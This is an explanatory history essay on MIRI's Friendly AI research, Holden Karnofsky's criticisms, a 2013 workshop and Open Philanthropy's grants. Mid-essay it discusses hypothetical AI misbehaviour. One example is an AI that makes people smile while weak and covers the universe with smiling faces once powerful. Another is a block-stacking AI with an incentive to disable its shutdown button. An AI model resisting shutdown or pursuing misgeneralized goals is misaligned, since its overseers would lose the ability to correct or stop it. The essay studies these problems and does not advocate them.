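Amodei asked whether MIRI could use a vision program in a Friendly AI if Google built the program by statistical learning within 10 or 20 years and nobody fully understood it. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, as long as the program only formed beliefs and used a well-understood algorithm. He wanted rigour in the parts that chose actions, and above all in those that changed the AI's own code, because a mistake there could permanently distort the AI's goals. He thought developers could use components from a big conglomerate of AI programs in a Friendly design, but probably could not make the whole conglomerate Friendly afterwards.

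He wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning, for instance that each time the AI rewrote its own code, the change could be expected to improve it without adding a new chance of error. He did not expect anyone to prove theorems about the outside world, and he thought first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, was poorly suited to describing it. This corrects a common misunderstanding of MIRI's plan, but the proofs would still have covered a kind of AI that nobody had built.

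Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them for what they actually guaranteed. If someone draws 1,000 times from an unchanging barrel without a failure, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. (A statistician who wanted 95% confidence would put the limit at about 3 in 1,000.) But if an AI succeeds 10,000 times in simulation and then acts in the real world, that action is a draw from a different barrel. He expected an even larger change of context when an AI became superintelligent.

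Yudkowsky's example was an AI that produces smiles. While it is weak, it can only make people smile by making them happy, so its record looks excellent. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the universe with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They argued that an AI that could cause smiles would need a detailed understanding of people, and that a system that could not handle change would fail long before it became dangerous, because the world changes all the time. Yudkowsky answered that the AI in his example understands happiness perfectly well, and that its programmers made the mistake by inferring its goal from its behaviour.

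He thought mistaken beliefs were less dangerous than altered goals because "reality bites back". An AI that believes things fall upwards will make bad predictions and either correct itself or stop working. But if something alters a tenth of its goals, no failed prediction will reveal the error, even though the other nine tenths are intact. This was his best argument at the meeting, and the later experiments on OpenAI's o3 support it, although they used none of MIRI's mathematics.

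Yudkowsky was less successful at predicting what other people would work on. Steinhardt said that as people gave AI more complicated tasks, they would need ways to specify goals other than by hand. His example was a program that watches an expert drive and infers that smooth road is good and slippery road is bad. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone had already classified the types of road for the program. When Steinhardt called the more general problem real, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years. Less than four years later, Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues published a method for teaching a program a goal from people's choices between pairs of its attempts. AI companies later used versions of it to train language models.

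Yudkowsky was also too pessimistic about question-answering systems. Steinhardt described a system that would understand English as well as people do and answer from a database, and said that Amodei found it plausible. Yudkowsky thought such a system might be possible without goals, but that it would take 50 more years of work than a Friendly AI, because he expected people to need an AI with goals to help build it. Amodei said he had not known that Yudkowsky considered the idea too hard, and not necessarily unsafe or incoherent. Companies have since built systems that answer questions in fluent English, and nobody has built a Friendly AI of MIRI's kind. People still dispute whether those systems have goals, so their existence refutes Yudkowsky's view of the difficulty more clearly than his view of the danger.

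### "Not a big obstacle to AI"

Steinhardt assumed that MIRI worked on the Löbian obstacle because anyone building an AGI would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky said that this was "totally not" the case, and that it was entirely possible the real theory of AI would take another route on which the obstacle never appeared. He valued the problem because he could state it precisely enough for other people to start work on reflection, and he had very few such problems. He thought it "probable in the first place" that the problem would turn out to be irrelevant, though he would find it sad if the work taught nobody anything about how reflection works.

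This largely conceded Karnofsky's third objection on MIRI's best-known problem. The remaining defence was that the research was practice for something more useful. Scientists often study simplified problems for this reason, and it is a respectable one, but a donor then needs some evidence that the practice carries over to the real task, and MIRI had none in 2013.

MIRI also had a weak sense of where AI was going. Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky mainly meant an older style of research that celebrated networks nobody understood, and he believed that researchers now preferred methods with transparent internals. He added that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Amodei called this the central point of their disagreement.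 Yudkowsky was wrong about which methods would win, but he was right to worry about transparency, because the neural networks that later dominated AI are very hard to interpret.

Karnofsky accepted that people would eventually have to solve the philosophical problems, but he thought they should do so in "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI" rather than through pure theory, as they were doing then. He thought Friendly AI was so hard that the chance of solving it without the tools of such a laboratory was practically zero. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had expected him to think the problem was easier than MIRI supposed.

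### The button that an AI should leave alone

Steinhardt was much more excited about another question, which he had heard from Christiano. If an AI had unlimited computing power but did not know what its goal was supposed to be, how could it acquire the right one? Yudkowsky had similar problems in mind but could not state them as precisely as he could the Löbian obstacle. He suggested one about an AI with a shutdown button, and they spent the end of the meeting trying to agree on what the problem was.

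Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input at regular intervals and stops whenever it reads a 1. Yudkowsky said this missed the difficulty. Suppose an AI is designed to stack as many red blocks as possible, and expects to stack 100 if it keeps running but only 40 if somebody switches it off now. Shutting down would lose it 60 blocks, so it has a reason to block the shutdown button. If its designers give it a bonus worth 59 blocks for shutting down, it still has a slight reason to resist. With a bonus worth 61, it will press the button itself. With exactly 60, both outcomes score the same, so it has no reason to keep the button working or to include one in its successor.

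Steinhardt agreed that the shutdown problem was interesting, but thought that researchers had to solve several others first, including how an AI should represent itself as part of its surroundings. MIRI published a paper on shutdown, "Corrigibility", in 2015, but did not find a full solution. This problem was the closest to a practical danger of those discussed at the meeting, because a developer may need to stop an AI regardless of how it was built.

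### Whom should MIRI have tried to recruit?

Karnofsky thought that MIRI should spend more time with people like Steinhardt, who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics would pay attention. He thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained, and that it needed a field like string theory, with many brilliant people in many places.

Yudkowsky doubted that academics would make progress, because those who proposed designs for Friendly AI did not try to find flaws in them, which any computer security expert would do. Karnofsky answered that people criticise their own ideas once they take a subject seriously. He thought academics lacked only "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem by its importance, and would do good work on this problem if something else drew them to it. Amodei thought Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because all the evidence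 for Yudkowsky's special ability came from a field that hardly anyone else had entered.

They also disagreed about how to present problems. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough for academics to do the rest. Yudkowsky believed he had to solve perhaps half of a problem before he could hand it to anyone, and Steinhardt agreed that MIRI would get more help that way. In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that MIRI's main difficulty was a gap in culture and communication (summarised in MIRI, 2014). He would start from the harm that badly engineered systems can do and the growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had once drafted such a paper, but said that some people were not excited by the approach.

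Muehlhauser also worried that if a whole field worked on Friendly AI, the resulting knowledge could help somebody build an unsafe AGI, so MIRI might have to keep some of its work secret. Karnofsky suggested studying how people had handled dangerous technologies in the past. He and Amodei believed it was fairly easy to get powerful people to act on a safety concern, but Yudkowsky thought it was hard. He thought governments could understand the danger of engineered diseases, at least roughly, but not that of nanotechnology or AI.

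### Logical induction

MIRI's strongest theoretical result was logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues described in 2016. It is a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A person who has not calculated a distant digit of π will give each of the ten possibilities a 10% chance, although the digit is fixed. Ordinary probability theory does not justify this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

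Garrabrant's group treated probabilities as prices. In their setup, each statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the system announces a price for every ticket each day. A price of 10 cents for the ticket on "this digit is 7" means the system gives that statement a 10% chance. Traders, which are fairly fast computer programs, try to profit from patterns in the prices. The system counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The group proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. Roughly, it simulates more and more traders and sets each day's prices so that none of them can gain much.

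The method also handles sentences like W. For the statement "today's price for this ticket is below 30 cents", the price settles over time so close to 30 cents that no trader can exploit the difference. A logical inductor also learns what its own probabilities are and comes to trust its future ones. Unlike the probabilistic logic of 2013, it can be computed by an algorithm, so a computer could run it in principle.

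In practice it would be far too slow to use. Its guarantees apply in the long run, and it may be badly wrong for a very long time before then. It is also a theory of belief, and does not cover how an agent should act or which goal it should have. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015, considered it serious progress on two or perhaps three of the big open problems MIRI had set itself. The result was a success on MIRI's own terms and showed that the institute could do original mathematics, but it did not show that AI developers would need the result.

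Other researchers have continued to study the Löbian obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to the same obstacle, and offers two logics that avoid it while remaining a reasonable model of how people think. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) returned to the question of when agents "tile", or keep their properties over time, in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but note that he did not prove that such agents tile. Their paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. The theory was still at an early stage twelve years after the workshop.

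### MIRI turns to policy

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new research that involved much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He was not referring to the older mathematical research, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale. In January 2024, however, MIRI wrote that the whole field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI".

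In the same announcement Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, said that MIRI had changed its strategy during 2023 to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood it far better. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to halt a dangerous project or the whole field later.

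MIRI gave two main reasons. First, it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, its researchers' median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Second, it had found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it had thought possible. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present how likely AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario.

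Karnofsky and Amodei were therefore closer to the truth in 2013 about whether powerful people would take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky may still have been right that those people would not do what he considered necessary, since MIRI thought its new plan was very unlikely to succeed, though better than the others it knew of.

At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the new order of priorities, and wrote in the announcement that research was still the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term. This person wanted more experimental work, especially on how regulators could measure whether an AI was safe. In 2012, Karnofsky had asked for research tied to real systems.

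### The objections of 2012 after a decade of research

The record most supports Karnofsky's objection that early theory would become irrelevant. The leading AI systems are trained networks that do not prove their actions safe in a formal system, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise for them. Companies decide whether to trust a new model by testing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

MIRI would instead say that the theory went unused because companies built powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe, and that this makes the danger greater. The two explanations differ over whether better tools will solve the problem later, as Karnofsky expected, or people will lose control of AI first. Both fit a decade in which the mathematics had little practical use, so MIRI's failure to finish its theory cannot settle the question.

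Karnofsky's first objection, that a supposedly Friendly AGI would probably still end in disaster, has not been tested, because nobody has completed a design. MIRI is itself pessimistic and agrees with him about the difficulty. By 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting the technical work. But neither their pessimism nor the unsolved shutdown problem supports Karnofsky's figure of 90%.

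The mathematics answered part of Karnofsky's criticism of the organisation. He had complained that SI published little and had no way of telling whether it was failing. MIRI went on to produce theorems that outsiders could check, and later told its supporters that a major research programme had failed. It could find out whether its proofs were correct, but not whether they would make any AI safer, because it had no systems to test them on.

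## Why did Karnofsky later help fund the institute?

In 2012 Karnofsky told donors to withhold their money from the institute. Four years later Open Philanthropy, which he ran and which had grown out of GiveWell Labs, recommended a $500,000 grant to the institute, by then called MIRI. By 2020 it had recommended more than $14.7 million in total. He had come to believe that experts had no unstated answer to MIRI's warnings about AI and that the danger was badly neglected, though he never became nearly as confident in MIRI's research.

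### Still unconvinced in January 2014

Karnofsky's opinion had begun to soften by January 2014, when he met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to discuss existential risk. Part of their dispute was over what that term meant, according to the summary he wrote for MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). He had taken it to mean an event that kills everyone more or less at once. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also meant any future in which humanity falls far short of its potential, for instance by never settling space.

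In the full transcript by Muehlhauser and colleagues, Karnofsky said he had changed some, but not all, of his opinions of MIRI's strategy and organisation. Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need to control before he put some towards reducing risks such as engineered diseases and AI. Karnofsky answered that it was less than Good Ventures, a foundation, already had. He thought existential risks had far too little funding, and said paying for work on them was "certainly on the table".

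They still disagreed about AI itself. Karnofsky thought AGI "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing" if anyone built it. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were so worried about AI that they had doubts even about economic growth. They expected the extra money and people to speed up work on AI capabilities more than research on Friendly AI, because many teams can work on capabilities at once, whereas they expected Friendly AI research to proceed one step after another. Karnofsky compared growth to a giant wave that does a great deal of good, and said they feared the wave because of one fish in it. Yudkowsky asked whether their different pictures of AI explained the whole disagreement, and Karnofsky thought they might.

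He also described a way of giving that allowed him to fund work he doubted. Suppose that on one view a project will save a trillion future lives, while on another nobody can influence the distant future, so donors should relieve suffering now. A donor who multiplies lives by probabilities will nearly always follow the first view, because a trillion is so large. Karnofsky preferred to give the two views closer to equal weight, and he expected to put substantial resources into risky projects aimed at the far future.

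Yudkowsky objected with the example of an imaginary lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing a stranger $1 million. The stranger's average loss is $10, so no altruist should buy one. But someone who weighs each possible outcome only by its probability, ignoring the size of the loss, will buy every ticket on offer. Karnofsky answered that well-supported probabilities deserve different treatment from guesses. That deals with the ticket, whose odds are known, but it leaves open how firm an estimate has to be before a donor should rely on an expected-value calculation, and nobody had firm estimates for AI.

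### The missing experts

Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) on 6 September 2016, the day MIRI (2016) announced its grant. The issues were the risks of advanced AI, the effective altruism community, and the importance of feedback loops. He explains how he came to change his mind in a much longer version, linked from Open Philanthropy's blog.

In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that more important subjects are more likely to have a community of recognised experts. Hardly any experts endorsed SI, so he inferred that they had strong arguments against it but had not bothered to publish them. His best guess was that these arguments concerned the difference between tools and agents.

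Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He learned from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the questions. His organisation began a short investigation of AI risk in January 2014.

Later that year Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", that of giving a powerful AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools. By early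 2015, reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico had convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

The book was a useful test because it gave experts a reason to reply. Until then, their silence could have meant that they had a good answer or that they had never considered the question. The reaction to the book made the second explanation much more likely. But a whole field can overlook a good argument, and Karnofsky now thought that AI researchers had overlooked the danger. Their failure to think of the tool argument as well is therefore weak evidence against it.

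### Tools, feedback loops and the community

Karnofsky had better reasons for losing confidence in tool AI. In reinforcement learning, it seemed possible that an effective agent would be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers, and he had expected people to be able to see a tool's reasoning. In 2012 he had recognised both possibilities but thought them unlikely. In 2016 he saw a greater risk that tool AI would prove infeasible, though he did not abandon the idea.

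He also came to see feedback loops as less essential. He had once believed that hardly anything worked without repeated trial and correction, or without competition to weed out failures. But when his team reviewed 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, he was surprised by how many had come close to the original vision without much feedback. He also read about research institutions such as Bell Labs, which had produced great value with little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham impressed him too, for having argued from fairly simple logic for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women.

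A list of successes cannot show how often similar projects fail, and Karnofsky had warned donors about survivorship bias in 2012. He answered that many of the best cases came from a handful of the largest foundations, so they were probably not a few lucky winners among thousands. He also looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own subjects, and found fewer than he had expected. These checks support his modest conclusion that reasoning without feedback sometimes works, but they are weak evidence of how often it works for a problem as unfamiliar as AI.

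Third, Karnofsky's view of the people involved changed. He had thought that many in MIRI's community drew strange conclusions from short arguments without investigating them. By 2016 he regarded effective altruists as the nearest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. Further investigation had led him to several of the causes they favoured, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. He had also learned, partly from the January 2014 conversation, that the senior staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford expected to be able to argue that their key scenarios had a chance of at least 1%, or at least 10%, and did not rely on tiny probabilities.

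Karnofsky kept many of his 2012 views. He still considered feedback loops powerful and desirable, and thought that even the effective altruists who impressed him most gave them too little weight. He also thought it was still unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. And he still rejected the claim that nobody who cares about future generations could rationally give to GiveWell's top charities.

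### The first grant

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the first award, of $500,000, to August 2016. This was roughly a quarter of MIRI's annual spending, which was a little under $2 million. Open Philanthropy explained the decision at unusual length because it had "strong reservations" about the research and expected other donors to want a frank assessment.

MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour newer staff, to see what an additional researcher might contribute. The review then had several parts:

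- Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the first four papers, with two advisers reading each one.
- Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews.
- Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.
- The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to compare their impressions.

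The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. An exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a proof-checking program that can reason about itself. The paper's reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

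The advisers also generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to world-changing AI within 20 years. People who knew the field were now raising a concern close to Karnofsky's third objection of 2012, that theory written in advance would become irrelevant.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. If MIRI was right, the review was weak evidence about the quality of the research. Suppose hurried reviewers are unimpressed by 80% of good research of this kind and by 95% of poor research. A donor who began with even odds that the research was good would still put the chance at about 46% after an unfavourable review.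 But if reviewers need more time with the researchers than these had, it is hard for any outsider to find out whether the research is good, and Karnofsky had complained about that in 2012.

Open Philanthropy chose to give MIRI $500,000 a year, as the figure that best signalled its attitude. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire another four to six researchers, though it thought one could make a case for any sum from nothing to that amount.

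Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI at all had little to do with the institute's papers. MIRI had described the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention, and the advisers and decision-makers agreed that it deserved some support for this. It brought new researchers into the field, and its unusual pessimism about safety measures made it likely to look for flaws that others would miss. Some of its staff had begun work closer to machine learning, and its senior people had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its own assessment might be wrong.

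It also listed harms, believing that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. MIRI also had very little practical experience of machine learning. Even so, the grant was valuable publicity, and MIRI named it among its big recent developments in its fundraising appeal that October.

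### Larger grants on similar evidence

Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. In October 2017, before the two years were up, it recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. That came to $1.25 million a year, compared with the $1.5 million a year it had declined to give 14 months earlier.

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two main reasons for the grant. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research, but it was now more confident that the work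 had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

This sounds like the argument Karnofsky had rejected from SI's supporters, that even a tiny chance would justify a donation, but it differs in the size of the chance and the evidence for it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had an expert's assessment of a particular result. Still, one favourable review is weak support for $3.75 million, and Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make such a grant on that basis alone.

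The five grants were:

| Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | General support for one year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support for three years |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Retraining for people moving into AI safety |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support for two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support for two years |
| **Total** | **$14,756,250** | |

The total matches the EA Forum's page on MIRI, which gives "over $14.7 million" as of June 2022. According to Open Philanthropy, the small 2018 grant paid for stipends and guidance so that programmers could leave their jobs and spend three to six months preparing for safety work.

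Open Philanthropy did not base its last two grants on a new published assessment of the research. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee on support for effective altruism had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. It gave the same explanation in 2020 for a grant nearly three times as large. Donors therefore had much less detail about the reasons for the largest grant than for the first $500,000.

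Part of the increase came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who contributed $1.46 million of the 2020 grant, according to MIRI (2020). Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records the remaining $6,243,750. MIRI expected the 2020 grant and what was left of the 2019 grant to provide $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of its budget.

### The conditions of 2012

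In his 2012 post, Karnofsky said that good official replies, more impressive achievements or more impressive endorsements might change his mind. MIRI only partly met these conditions, and by 2016 he had relaxed one of them.

The official replies seem to have done little to change Karnofsky's mind. He did not list them among his reasons, and he still disagreed about AI 18 months after Muehlhauser's reply. A book that made much the same case more clearly influenced him, and other people's response to it influenced him most. This supports Muehlhauser's admission in 2012 that the institute had not explained itself well.

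MIRI's achievements mattered more. Karnofsky credited it with recognising the problem early and with running itself better, in particular with becoming more focused, as he had asked. Its technical work did not impress Open Philanthropy until logical induction received a favourable review in 2017.

Karnofsky had written in 2012 that his views would shift somewhat if Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil clearly endorsed SI's arguments. Neither man appears in his 2016 account. Russell's support was more relevant because he was a leading AI researcher, but he had agreed that the problem mattered without endorsing MIRI's approach to it. Karnofsky also decided that he had given endorsements too much weight, and wrote that he would be less likely in future to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an argument. He had concluded that there were no clear experts on AI risk, so it made sense to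 stop waiting for their approval, though this also removed a test that MIRI's research might still have failed.

### New evidence or new company?

Karnofsky expected some readers to suspect that he had absorbed the opinions of the people around him, and it was reasonable to ask whether he had. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had moved from Bostrom's institute to Open Philanthropy and led the investigation of the first grant to MIRI. Muehlhauser had left MIRI for Karnofsky's organisation in 2015, although Open Philanthropy attributed the judgements behind the grant mainly to Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky. Christiano, one of the advisers, had collaborated with MIRI, which Open Philanthropy gave as another reason for choosing recent papers.

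Karnofsky called his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He said his other housemates were not closely tied to the community and he met its members mostly through work. He attributed his change of mind mainly to new observations. He did not think he had earlier misunderstood MIRI's basic logic or rejected it out of stubbornness.

People are poor judges of what influences them, so his own account cannot settle this. The dates support it a little. Beckstead had argued with him about existential risk in 2010, and both Beckstead and Amodei had read a draft of the 2012 critique, but knowing them had not stopped him from publishing it. The first grant is stronger support. Someone who had simply adopted his friends' loyalties would probably have praised MIRI's research, but he and his colleagues published a harsh assessment of it and declined to give the larger sum.

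Social influence could also have affected Karnofsky indirectly, by shaping the evidence he saw. He learned much of what he knew about AI researchers' views secondhand, from friends in the field. Friends who already took the danger seriously may have noticed weak objections more readily than strong ones. But the praise for *Superintelligence* and Russell's statement were public, so anyone could check them.

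Psychological explanations are also easy to find for either opinion. When Karnofsky rejected MIRI's arguments, some of its supporters told him that he was only reacting to how absurd the arguments sounded. He acknowledged that this might have been a factor, perhaps a major one. A psychological cause can explain why someone holds a belief, but not whether the belief is true, so the case for funding MIRI depends on the reasons Open Philanthropy gave.

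### From philanthropy to Anthropic

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute that had taken him on as a visiting scholar. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he was no longer much involved in making grants. He planned to study which AI abilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to detect them early, and what protection they would require. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

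In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, the AI company Dario Amodei co-founded. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had not announced the move. They also noted that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. According to Harvard's profile of him, he mainly works on designing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about the safety of its models. At Carnegie he had defended such commitments as a pragmatic way to reduce the risks of AI.

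Karnofsky and MIRI agree, as they did in 2012, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they still differ over what to do about it. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards AI more capable than people, while Karnofsky works on safety rules at one of the companies the halt would apply to.
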